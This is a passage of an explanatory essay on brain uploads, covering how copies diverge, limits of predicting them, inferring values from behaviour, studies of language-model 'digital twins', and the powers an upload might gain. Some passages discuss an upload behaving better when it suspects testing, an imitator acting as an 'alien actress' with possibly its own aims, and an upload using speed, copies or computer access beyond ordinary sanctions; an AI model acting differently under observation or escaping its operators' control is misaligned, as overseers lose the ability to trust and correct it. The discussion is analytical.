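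Ines has a body and the keys to the house, which her upload lacks. After a month, she has had thirty evenings with her daughter that the upload doesn't remember, while the upload has spent that month learning to live on a server. Their choices are no longer symmetrical either, because Ines would be giving up a house she lives in and the upload would be giving up a claim to one. Each of these differences reduces what Ines can infer about the upload's decision from her own.

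Some choices might diverge sooner than others. Carlsmith suggests that copies who are just playing around could diverge quickly even if their psychological differences were minor, but what matters is whether they match when the stakes are real. If Ines has never cheated anyone, she and her upload might both remain honest long after they had stopped liking the same music. Carlsmith even argues for cooperating with a copy whose values the authorities changed during copying, as long as the two players' choices are correlated enough and both gain enough.

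Two exact copies in identical situations would both claim the house or both give way, so their matching choices would not settle who gets it. They would need something outside themselves to tell them apart, such as a coin toss they had both agreed to accept.

Nobody has tried any of this with copied people, and the arguments assume players who know they are copies and think carefully about what follows. Another, more ordinary reason for Ines and her upload to cooperate is that they would have to keep dealing with each other. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas* (2022) draws on game theory to argue that players should be selfish in a single round but cooperate when the rounds continue indefinitely. If the upload cheats Ines over the house this year, she can refuse to help with the theorem next year. This gives the upload a reason to behave well even after their memories and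 values have diverged, but only while it still needs something from her.

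## Why identical copies diverge and resist prediction

Two copies of a program will behave identically for as long as they run if they start in the same state, receive the same inputs at the same steps, contain nothing random, and run on hardware that makes no mistakes. Two uploads could therefore stay identical for years. If engineers started them in identical virtual rooms and sent them the same recorded messages at the same steps, both would get up from their chairs at the same step and hum the same tune.

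Even random noise in the simulation need not make identical copies diverge. Programs usually get their noise from a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns a starting number (the seed) into a long series of numbers with no obvious pattern. The same seed always gives the same series, so engineers who recorded the seed and the inputs could replay an upload's whole day.

In practice, something would soon differ between two copies. Ines and her upload had different evenings, but even a message that reaches one copy a step late is enough to make them diverge. The copies might also have different random seeds, or run on hardware that draws its random numbers from physical noise. Rounding can also separate them, because computers keep a limited number of digits and the order in which numbers are added can change the last one. In the most common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes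 out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A simulated neuron may add up thousands of inputs, and a computer that divides the work among many processors does not always add them in the same order. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows the computation.

### How fast a small difference grows

In a chaotic system, the difference between two copies grows on average like this:

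δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the difference at the start, δ(t) is the difference after time t, and λ is the growth rate. If λ is negative, the difference shrinks. In the circuit of two mutually inhibiting neurons, λ was w − 1 while both neurons were active.

Suppose two uploads start with a difference of one part in a billion, and it doubles every 50 milliseconds (a λ of about 14 per second). This rate is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it for a whole human brain. Thirty doublings take 1.5 seconds and multiply the difference by about a billion. By then the two patterns of activity differ as much as one brain's activity does at two unrelated moments, and the difference stops growing. Because the growth is exponential, extra precision helps little. Making the starting difference a thousand times smaller adds ten doublings, which delays full divergence by another half a second.

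*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) measured how a small disturbance spreads in the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. One extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, there would be over 20,000 extra spikes after three steps. Growth like that cannot last, or any stray spike could set off a seizure, but it is enough to change which neurons fire and when. The team calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus.

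*Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* describes a related experiment in six awake mice. Researchers used light to stimulate one neuron in the visual cortex for a tenth of a second while recording 100 to 300 of its neighbours. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the neighbours were firing more, and fewer than 1% were firing less.

So two uploads that differed by a single spike would probably soon have different spikes throughout the cortex. Whether they would behave differently is less clear. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mostly on a rate code, in which the number of spikes over a period carries the information and their exact timing matters little. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* gives the example of a model network that estimates the causes of its inputs. Adding very little noise noticeably shifted the spike times but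 had virtually no effect on the accuracy of its estimates. With 30 times as much noise, the activity looked quite different, but accuracy fell only modestly.

Shared inputs can also make two copies' activity more similar again. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) simulated a piece of rat cortex in which neurons released their transmitters partly at random. Its activity diverged rapidly and chaotically, but weak input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, briefly overcame the chaos and made spike times reliable. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) recorded neurons in live mice as they touched things with their whiskers, and found that the responses often varied as little as theory allows. Two uploads watching the same film might therefore have more similar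 activity than two daydreaming in the dark.

Small differences in neural activity do sometimes affect behaviour. *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* (Knauer and Stüttgen, 2019) reviews evidence that activating a single cortical neuron can measurably affect an animal's movement and perception. The effect presumably matters most when a choice is nearly balanced. Suppose two uploads of the same man receive the same invitation to join a choir. One accepts at once, while the other decides to answer the next day and forgets. A year later, only the first has a new circle of friends, though both have always cared equally about singing.

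### Genetically identical mice and fish

Nobody can yet watch two copied brains diverge, so the nearest evidence comes from animals with the same genes. Freund and colleagues ran one of the best-known experiments in 2013, and Science in the Classroom reprints their paper with notes for students as *New neurons stand out from the crowd*. Forty female mice from one inbred strain lived together for three months in a large enclosure with several levels, connecting tubes and nesting boxes. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went.

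The team measured how evenly each mouse covered the enclosure, using a score called roaming entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of finding the mouse at antenna i. A mouse that stays at one antenna scores zero, and a mouse that divides its time equally among all 20 gets the highest possible score. The team averaged each mouse's score within each of four successive 24-day periods and kept a running total of the averages. The variance of this total across the 40 mice grew by a factor of 22 between the first period and the last.

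That figure exaggerates how much the mice diverged. Even if no mouse had changed its habits, every total would have been four times as large by the end, and the variance would have grown by a factor of 16. Better evidence is that a mouse's early score did not reliably predict how fast its total rose later, so the later differences were not just the early ones continuing. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* reports a later experiment with 38 mice that avoids this problem by comparing separate scores for four blocks of 21 nights. The differences between mice still grew, as some kept roaming widely while others covered less and less of the cage.

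Freund and colleagues also found that mice with higher exploration totals had grown more new neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The correlation was 0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in neuron growth. It does not show whether exploring produced the neurons, the neurons encouraged exploring, or both.

The mice lived in a group, so they might have pushed one another into different roles. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, removed that possibility by isolating some newborn Amazon mollies, an all-female fish species whose young are clones of their mother. They took twelve newborns from each brood and housed some alone from the day they were born, some after a week with three siblings, and the rest after four weeks. At seven weeks old, each fish swam alone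 in a bare circular tank on four days, and a computer measured how far it swam in five minutes. The final groups had 31, 31 and 32 fish.

Among the fish kept apart from birth, lasting differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation in distance. Most of the rest was variation in the same fish from one day to the next. Spending early life with other fish did not make individuals differ more from each other. Bierbach and colleagues suggest that tiny differences in smell, food or water temperature, or chance events during development, may have made the fish diverge. They also raise the possibility of epigenetic differences, chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering the genes themselves.

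Some differences between clones begin before birth. Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, filmed 107 Amazon mollies for 12 hours a day through their first four weeks. The identity of a fish's mother accounted for about 66% of the variation in swimming speed, even though the mothers and offspring were all clones. Each fish's habits also became more consistent as it grew, whether or not the researchers had added a predator's scent to the water.

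Clones are weaker evidence than copied brains would be, because genes influence how a brain grows but do not specify each connection. Two clones have never had the same brain, whereas two accurate uploads would start with the same connections, memories and habits. The animals were also young, and an upload would more likely come from an adult with settled habits. Both differences suggest that uploads would diverge more slowly than clones. But the fish spent their lives in nearly identical tanks, while two uploads might have different jobs in different cities. The animals show that similar surroundings are not enough to keep two similar brains alike, but not how long two uploads would take to become noticeably different.

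### Would noise turn the copy into someone else?

Shores (2011) argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that noise could make even a perfect copy of a person become a different person. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested using pseudo-random numbers for an emulation's noise. Shores doubts that these would be adequate, because some researchers describe the brain's irregularities as 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot classed such noise as "wild" randomness. In wild randomness, as in a stock market, extreme events happen far more often than a bell curve would predict, and one odd event can have effects long afterwards.

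Shores then supposes that engineers could reproduce the wild noise after all, and compares copying the brain to copying a slot machine. An exact duplicate would make the original predictable, because it would reveal every result in advance. A duplicate with its own random results would preserve the unpredictability but pay out at different times. A brain copy with its own wild noise is like this second duplicate, and Shores concludes that it and its original might "veer off wildly" from each other.

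It is doubtful that 1/f noise implies wild extremes. The term 1/f describes how strong the slow fluctuations are compared with the fast ones, and a programmer can produce such noise from ordinary bell-curve noise. A neuron's voltage also stays within a range of about a tenth of a volt, so it cannot jump without limit as a share price might. Shores also argues that analog noise helps neurons learn because it can take any value, but a digital program can use steps much finer than the brain's noise.

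The slot machine also suggests a different conclusion from the one Shores draws, which is that a copy can be faithful if it has the same tendencies as the original, even when their individual actions differ. A casino owner who orders a second machine of the same model wants the same odds, and would suspect a fault if both machines always hit the jackpot together. Similarly, if a man forgets about one birthday in ten, a copy that also forgets about one in ten is a good likeness, even if he forgets his brother's and the copy forgets his aunt's.

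Shores is right that chance can have lasting effects. The forgotten birthday might start a feud with the aunt that the original never has. But the original's own life could diverge in the same way if he lived the same year twice.

### How stable character is

People's moment-to-moment choices can be unpredictable while their character stays much the same. Psychologists measure how stable a trait is with rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores at two times. It is high if the people who were more anxious than others the first time are still more anxious than others the second time. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 152 studies and estimated the correlation over 6.7 years. It rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, then levelled off at around 0.74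 between ages 50 and 70.

If the scores follow a bell curve, 0.74 means that the more sociable of two people picked at random from the oldest group would still be the more sociable nearly seven years later about 77% of the time. Some of the apparent change is error in the questionnaires, so real character is probably a little steadier than that.

Many of the early studies were small and used measures that only loosely match the traits psychologists study today. Far more data are now available. *Personality Stability and Change*, a recent meta-analysis, uses 189 samples with 178,503 people for rank-order stability alone, and starts from the premise that traits are both stable and changeable throughout life. The public tends to overestimate how fixed personality is, as indicated by the title of Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), *Personality traits are less stable than people think*.

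The correlation between a copy and its living original would be lower than 0.74, because both change. If their scores each had a correlation of 0.74 with the score at the time of copying, and they changed independently, the correlation between the two would be 0.74 × 0.74, or about 0.55. It would be higher if aging changed both in the same way. Even at 0.55, they would be much more alike than strangers. But the people in these studies all had human bodies and fairly ordinary lives, so the numbers may not hold for someone who has moved to a server. Trait scores are also coarse, so two equally conscientious copies could give opposite answers to the same job offer.

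### What the complete program reveals

Suppose the missing biological data were available and an observer had the upload's complete program and current state. Everything the upload did would then follow from that program and state, together with its inputs and noise. The observer might still have no idea what the upload would do, because the program would be an enormous list of connection strengths, not a description of dispositions such as keeping promises unless frightened.

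Two theorems from computer science seem to make prediction even harder. The halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this correctly for every program and every input. If a program H could, a programmer could use it to write another program, D, which takes any program's code and uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. D runs forever if H's answer is "it stops", and stops if H's answer is "it runs forever". When D receives its own code, either answer H gives about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

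Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in the 1950s. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it concerns what a program computes rather than how it is written. No general method can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. One example is whether a program will ever output a threat, whatever input it receives.

Neither theorem rules out predicting a finite run. Given a recording of the next hour's inputs and noise, anyone can find out whether an upload will threaten somebody in that hour by running the program for an hour's worth of steps. The theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs whose time and memory are unlimited. It can still be possible to prove something about a particular program, for example that one that can only print "yes" or "no" never threatens anyone.

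The theorems do not strictly apply to a computer with a fixed amount of memory. Such a computer has a limited number of possible states, so a deterministic program running on it without new inputs must eventually stop or repeat itself. But 300 bits of memory already have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and an emulation would need vastly more memory than that, so an observer could not check every possible future.

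The trick in the halting proof has an everyday counterpart. Suppose an upload hates being predictable, so when it learns which of two dishes it is forecast to order, it orders the other. The forecast can be right every time if it stays in a sealed envelope, but it is always wrong if the upload reads it before ordering, because reading it is a new input. Anyone who wants to use forecasts to bargain with an upload, or to warn it about its own behavior, has to allow for the effect of revealing them.

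### Running a copy to see what happens

Some processes can be predicted without working through every step. A formula, for example, gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 as 5,050 without adding them one at a time. No one knows of a comparable formula for a brain, and a simplified model of an upload might omit the detail that decides a close choice. The exact forecast that needs the least computation may therefore come from making another copy and running it. On a computer ten times as fast, this second upload would go through a day in 2.4 hours.

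The copy needs the right inputs, however, and those depend on other people. If the upload is about to argue with its sister, the forecaster needs to know how she will reply to each thing it might say, which would require a copy of her too. If the upload's noise comes from physical hardware, a trial run shows only one of the things it might do, so the forecaster has to repeat the run with different noise and count how often each result occurs.

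Counting how often copies of an upload do something works badly for rare actions. Suppose 100 copies each spend an afternoon alone with an open cash box, and none steals. If each copy had a 3% chance of stealing, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result. At that rate, there would be about 30 thefts in 1,000 such afternoons.

A trial run also reveals little about situations unlike the trial. The 100 copies were rested, calm and not in debt. The two-neuron circuits differed only under stress, and the same might be true of uploads, so a long record of behaviour in calm conditions may not distinguish an upload that would steal in a crisis from one that wouldn't. The upload might also suspect that it is being tested. People behave better when they think someone is watching, and an accurate copy of a person would do the same.

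Still, a tester could learn things from an upload that no psychologist can learn from a person. A person remembers taking a test, but the tester can restart an upload from a saved state with no memory of it and change one detail, such as the amount in the box or whether the upload slept the night before. If the seed and everything else stay the same, any difference in the upload's behavior must come from that change. The tester could find out in advance when the upload would act dishonestly, as long as somebody thinks of the right conditions to try.

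### Why behaviour does not settle what an agent wants

Even a complete record of what an upload would do in every possible situation would not determine what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for a simple mathematical model of an agent. The agent has a policy, π, which gives its action in each situation. They explain the policy with two hidden parts. A reward function, R, gives the value of each action to the agent in each situation. A planner, p, turns those values into actions, and includes all the agent's biases and lapses. A pair fits the agent if

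p(R) = π

An observer who knows the policy π completely still has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R, and every reward function fits π under some planner. This is because one possible planner produces π regardless of the reward.

For example, the woman walked past the wine shop on Tuesday, when she was rested, and bought a bottle on Thursday, when she was exhausted. Every row of the table is consistent with what she did on both days.

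| What she wants | How she turns it into action |
| --- | --- |
| To stay sober on weeknights | Well when rested, badly when exhausted |
| To walk past when rested and buy wine when exhausted | Perfectly |
| The opposite of whatever she does | As badly as possible |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed routine that ignores what she wants |

Most people would choose the top row and think the others silly. Armstrong and Mindermann show that scientists' usual preference for simple explanations does not justify this choice. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Any explanation has to generate her whole policy, and the lower three rows require hardly anything more. The top row also has to specify which of her acts are mistakes and how large each one is, so its program is probably longer. They argue for this last point but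 do not prove it, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

They do prove that reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost no complexity. For any planner p, define a reversed planner, −p, that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. So if the top row fits her behaviour, an equally good and about equally simple explanation is that she longs to drink every weeknight and her planner is reversed. A helper who relied on her behaviour alone might conclude that she wants to drink, and so buy her wine.

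Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about what someone else wants. One such assumption might be that if she regrets the bottle on Friday, buying it was probably a mistake. Asking her still requires assumptions, because her answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that she is honest and knows what she wants.

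Observers could inspect an upload's program as well as its behaviour. If the program compares the outcomes of possible plans and picks the better one, the upload seems unlikely to be choosing as badly as possible by its own standards. But observers would still have to decide which internal signals count as wanting. A strong burst of simulated dopamine outside a wine shop could be a desire or a compulsion. The case of a Parkinson's patient who disapproved of gambling but kept buying lottery tickets suggests how hard it can be to tell which.

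The problem disappears if the only aim is to predict what the upload will do, because the policy is enough for that. It also matters less when comparing an upload with its original. If both would act identically in every situation, any consistent way of inferring values from behaviour gives the same answer for both, as it would for a perfect imitation trained on behaviour. The problem returns when the two act differently. If the upload buys wine on three exhausted evenings out of four, and the original bought it on one, the same extra purchases could mean that the upload cares less about being alert for her children, or that it cares as much but is worse at resisting.

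## How well language-model copies predict the people they copy

A perfect imitation of someone's behaviour would predict them as well as an emulation could, however it worked inside. Nobody has made one, but researchers have used language models to imitate thousands of particular people, often calling the results digital twins. Researchers had already fitted models to one person's choices in a single task, but these copies can respond to almost any question asked in words. Like the model trained on a diary, they imitate a person's answers without copying the brain, so their mistakes are weak evidence about the mistakes an upload would make. But researchers can ask each copy and its living original the same questions, which they couldn't do with an upload made by a destructive scan. These comparisons show how easily a tester can overrate a copy.

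### A thousand interviewed people

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The AI followed a script written by sociologists, which covered people's life stories and their views on society, and added its own follow-up questions. To make a copy, the team put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They used the same model for every copy.

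The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they did it all again, because people do not always give the same answer twice. The team divided each copy's accuracy by its original's consistency. On the survey, the averages were:

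retest-adjusted accuracy = 68.85% / 81.25% ≈ 0.85

A score of 0.85 means the copy matched the person's answer about 69% of the time. Random guessing would have scored about 0.33 on this scale. Copies given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71, so the interview raised the score by about 0.14.

The copies were worse at predicting people's choices in the games, in which players decided how much money to share, keep or entrust to someone else. Copies made from interviews predicted these choices no more accurately than copies made from demographic facts. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues reran the study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the problem remained. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview copies' predictions were off by 0.28 on average, the same error as predicting the average choice for everyone. When people played the games again, their choices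 differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.21.

The team attributes this to "hyper-rationality", because the copies tended to choose whatever earned the most. They also suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. A conversation with an upload is a poor test of its impulses for the same reason.

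Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, which develops such simulations, after they had designed the study and collected the data. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls the result the strongest evidence available for this kind of likeness, but notes that it is narrow. The study compared recorded answers. Nobody who knew the originals talked to the copies, as a personalised Turing test would require, and nobody followed the pairs over time.

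### Familiar questions and new ones

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for making such copies. They asked 2,058 Americans over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and choices, and repeated some of the questions in a later session. Copies given a person's other answers were 71.7% accurate on the repeated questions, while people were 81.7% accurate at reproducing their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 88%, but random guessing would have scored 72% on the same measure, because many questions had only two options or gave partial credit for a near miss.

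At the group level, the copies reproduced about half of the well-known effects that the experiments tested. Their failures had a pattern, which two questions illustrate. One offered a vaccine that had a 5% chance of killing the patient, to protect against a flu that had a 10% chance of doing so. About 45% of the people refused it, compared with 4% of the copies. The other asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, after mentioning a high or low number that usually pulls people's estimates towards it. Almost 99% of the copies gave the correct answer, 54, because they drew on the language model's knowledge instead of imitating people's ignorance.

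The same group then tested the copies on new material in 19 further studies with 1,784 of the original participants (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*). The researchers measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job, and varied how much the model knew about each person.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
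| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question alone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy measures how close the copy's answer came to the person's, with 1 for an exact match. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had copies that did the same. Copies based on two and a half hours of questions were barely more accurate than copies based on the 14 facts, though the questions helped the model rank people. A correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people's answers.

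The copies' group averages were off by about a third of a standard deviation, which makes them roughly as informative as asking ten real people. The copies also varied less than the humans did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

The researchers included both classic experiments and ones that no model could have read about. In a classic experiment on defaults, the copies strongly favored the preselected option, as people do, but they did not show this effect in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the published result, so a copy may look most human in the situations that psychologists have written about most.

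### How a copy can match by being ordinary

Suppose Rosa answers ten yes-or-no questions about what she would do. She gives the same answer as most people on eight of them, such as whether she would return a lost wallet or visit a sick friend. She differs on the other two. Most people say they would forgive a brother who never repaid a loan and would turn down a promotion that meant firing a friend. Rosa says she would not forgive the brother and would take the promotion.

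A program that has no information about Rosa and always gives the most common answer matches her on eight questions out of ten. If Rosa repeats nine of her ten answers on a retest, the program's retest-adjusted accuracy is 8/9, or 89%, but her brother would still find it a poor likeness. A second program that got both of her unusual answers right and missed two of the ordinary ones would also score 89%, even though it captures how she differs from most people.

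In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared language-model copies with a simpler method, which predicts that everybody will answer each question with the average of other people's answers. The simpler method was more accurate than the copies in all four datasets they examined, including those of Toubia and Peng. On the Twin-2K-500 questions, its retest-adjusted accuracy was 92.6%, against 89.0% for the copies. It had an advantage, because the averages came from real answers to the same questions and the copies were made without them. But the result shows that a score near 90% is no evidence that a copy resembles a particular person.

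To measure the likeness directly, the team split each answer into parts:

answer = average answer + person's general tendency + person's response to this question + noise

Because the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered some questions twice, the team could separate noise from lasting differences. Noise made up 39% of the variation around the average answers. Another 6% came from people's general tendency to answer most questions higher or lower than others do. The remaining 55% came from their responses to particular questions, such as Rosa's view of unpaid loans. The copies recovered about a tenth of this last part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it.

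The copies contained some information about their originals. When Ahn and colleagues swapped predictions between participants in Peng's studies, their small match with individual differences almost disappeared.

Other studies from 2026 had mostly similar results. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that copies can reproduce average effects but reveal little about which individuals differ from the average, and that newer models did not reliably fix this. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reported that models matched the spread of a group's answers much better than they matched individuals, whom they predicted no better than simple baselines did. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that predictions of people's personality scores often stayed close to what the model would have guessed for anyone.

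The best contrary result comes from Park's revision, in which the copies clearly picked up something individual about their originals. Copies given both the interview and survey answers agreed with their originals on 73% of the General Social Survey questions, but agreed with a simulation that had no information about the person on only 64%. People matched their own answers on 80%.

The difference may arise because a copy predicts a person well on questions close to the information it was given, but gives a typical answer on others. The survey copies predicted some attitudes from other attitudes in the same survey, although the team removed the question being asked. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within Twin-2K-500, where the copies captured far more of people's individual responses on ten questions about government policy than on the rest.

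An upload would need the same check. If it agreed with its original on nine questions out of ten, a tester would have to find out how often a stranger would also agree with the original, and then check whether the upload matched the original's unusual answers.

### Costly choices and temptation

Park's games are the clearest test of choices that cost people money, but the sums were small. Much of the other evidence is about what people say they would do. In *SimBench* (2025), a collection of 20 datasets about groups rather than individuals, models were best at simulating stated opinions and worse at choices, such as gambles and moral dilemmas. They did especially badly on a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others for gain, where even the best models were often less accurate than assuming that every answer was equally likely. Developers train these models to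 be helpful and harmless, which may make it hard for them to simulate people who are neither. Peng's copies were also less accurate on questions where one answer would make a person look good, and they tended to give that answer.

Park, Toubia and Peng did not test whether copies give in to temptation when the people they copy do, such as whether a copy of a man trying to stop gambling would place a bet on the night he did. They also did not test what a copy would do after three nights without sleep. Peng's new studies presented unfamiliar questions but did not test how a copy would act in an unfamiliar life, which an upload would face. A language-model copy also has no hunger or tiredness of its own, so it could only guess at their effects from its notes and from what it had read about other people.

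### Imitation outside its training data

Training a copy on human answers can improve its predictions for the experiments it was trained on without improving them for new experiments. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on 170 social science experiments. Its predictions accounted for 7.6% of the differences between people on those experiments, but only 0.7% on 40 experiments outside its training data. A general model without this training accounted for 1.8% on the same 40. A second version of the trained model, produced by another method, did no better than the general model on the new experiments.

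A more basic worry is that even a flawless record of imitation would not show how the imitator works. The essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* presents a version of this argument, which it credits to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose Rosa has a 30% chance of walking out of a tense meeting. A program could produce one thing she might do by simulating her brain once. But developers usually train an imitator by scoring the probability it gave to what the person actually did. To arrive at 30%, the imitator would have to simulate Rosa many times and count, or find a cleverer shortcut. Giving accurate probabilities is therefore harder than acting as Rosa would, and training may produce something more capable than she is, which works out what she would do as an "alien actress" might study a part. In a situation unlike any in training, an emulation would still run on a copy of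 Rosa's brain, while the imitator would rely on its own way of thinking and might not act as she would.

The copies' knowledge of the 54 African countries is a mild example, since it came from the underlying model, but it does not show that the model has aims of its own. The essay's author says it is unclear whether such a predictor would want anything beyond predicting well. He accepts the argument but thinks the problem is solvable. If Rosa's next act followed with certainty from what the imitator could observe, a single simulation would predict it, and the actress would have no advantage over a faithful model of Rosa.

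He therefore proposes training the imitator on recordings of the person's brain and other measurements of the body, as well as on their actions. The program could take an obvious shortcut by learning to detect decisions the brain has already made. To prevent that, the developers would supply older and older recordings as training went on, so that the program had to model how the decision came about. They would also start with a new model, because a large existing one might already be far more capable than the person. He says the biggest obstacle is the outside world. If Rosa's next act depends on a phone call that isn't evident from the recordings, the program has to predict the caller too.

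This is only a proposal. The evidence on richer data so far comes from people's words and answers, and it is mixed. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) finds that fuller profiles make copies more accurate, but each addition helps less than the last. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Data about other people does not easily replace data about the person being copied. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes Centaur, a model trained on over ten million choices by more than 60,000 people. When Peng's group based their copies on Centaur, the copies did worse than those based on the general-purpose model.

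The copies may predict poorly partly because the language models make poor use of the personal records. A simple statistical method that used the same records, along with other people's answers to each question, explained two to three times as much of the difference between people as the language models did. It still explained only 9% of that difference in Peng's studies and 15% in Twin-2K-500. Brain recordings might supply some of what the questionnaires miss, such as how strongly a person feels an urge that they resist, but the developers would have to record the person while they were resisting it.

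## What an upload might do with sudden power

The language-model copies answered questions about fairly ordinary lives, whereas an upload might think faster than the people around it, exist as several copies, and survive accidents that would have killed its original. Even if it kept all of the original's values and impulses, it would have options that the original never had.

| Power | What the upload could do | What limits it |
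| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Do several days' thinking in one | The cost of computers, and the slower pace of everyone it deals with |
| Copying | Put a hundred workers with the same skills on one job | Each copy needs its own computers, and the copies may quarrel |
| Backups | Take a fatal risk and restart if it goes wrong | Somebody has to keep the backup and agree to run it |
| Direct access to computers | Read files, run programs and move money without a keyboard | What its operators connect it to, and how secure those systems are |
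| Freedom from ordinary sanctions | Ignore threats of prison or injury | Whoever controls the hardware can pause or delete it |

Roger Dearnaley lists several of these advantages in *3. Uploading*, an essay in his series on AI and ethics. He adds that uploads could exchange information faster than people do, and that slightly different copies could almost certainly merge again. Merging is more doubtful than he suggests, because nobody knows how to combine two sets of memories stored in connections that have changed in different ways. Even with a direct link to a computer, an upload would also lack skills the original never learned, so a florist's upload would have to learn to program before it could hack into a bank.

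### How fast an upload could think

Many people's fears about uploads start with speed and copying. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* discusses *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a society of uploads. Faster hardware and repeated copying could turn one upload into "a vast population of hyperfast thinkers". In Hanson's book, a typical upload runs about a thousand times faster than a person, so it would experience nearly three years in a day.

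A 2026 memo on whether emulations could make advanced AI safer gives a much lower figure. Its author calculated the numbers with help from the language model Claude and presents them as rough. The memo assumes fairly detailed neurons, 170 trillion synapses, and time steps of a tenth of a millisecond. Updating every synapse at every step would take about 200,000 H100s, a chip that AI companies use in large numbers. But cortical neurons fire only one to five times a second on average, so almost all of those updates would change nothing. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives avoids most of the computation.

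Memory then becomes the main limit, because the program still has to store the state of every synapse. The memo estimates this at about two million gigabytes, after dropping many of the weakest synapses and storing some numbers less precisely. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes:

2,000,000 / 80 = 25,000 chips

The memo rounds this to about 20,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to 40,000. Each chip would simulate about 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds to calculate one step. The faster the upload runs, the less time there is for each step.

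| Speed compared with a person | Time available per step | Can the chips keep up? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 100 microseconds | Yes |
| 5× | 20 microseconds | Yes, with about 9 left for synapses and communication |
| 10× | 10 microseconds | No |
| 1,000× | 0.1 microseconds | No, since light travels only 30 metres in that time |

At $2 per chip per hour, an upload would cost about $40,000 an hour to run. If it ran at five times human speed, each hour it experienced would cost $8,000, which is 40 times what the memo assumes for a senior professional. The memo projects that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough to run about 2,000 uploads if the chips were used for nothing else.

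Several of these assumptions could be wrong. Nobody has tested whether an emulation would still behave like the original after losing most of its weakest synapses. If it wouldn't, or if a faithful copy needs more chemical detail, the upload would need more chips. But the memo also assumes that all the chips must synchronise at every step, which may be too strict. A spike often takes a millisecond or more to reach its target, so the chips could exchange spikes in batches. A rich owner could also spread one upload over more chips to make it faster. The estimate uses today's hardware, while even optimistic researchers put a model of a human brain about twenty years away. By then, a much faster upload might be affordable.

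Judging by the memo, an upload built soon is unlikely to think a thousand times faster than a person, though a later one might. Even five-fold speed would be a large advantage. An upload could do a year's thinking in about ten weeks, and a hundred copies could do a century's worth in the same time. But anything that depends on the outside world, such as growing a crop or winning an election, would take as long as it does now.

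### The same values with different consequences

A person's behaviour depends partly on what they expect to happen to them. Suppose a bookkeeper can steal some money, and the theft is worth 100 to her in arbitrary units. Being caught would cost her 300. If p is the chance of being caught, then:

expected value of stealing = 100 − 300p

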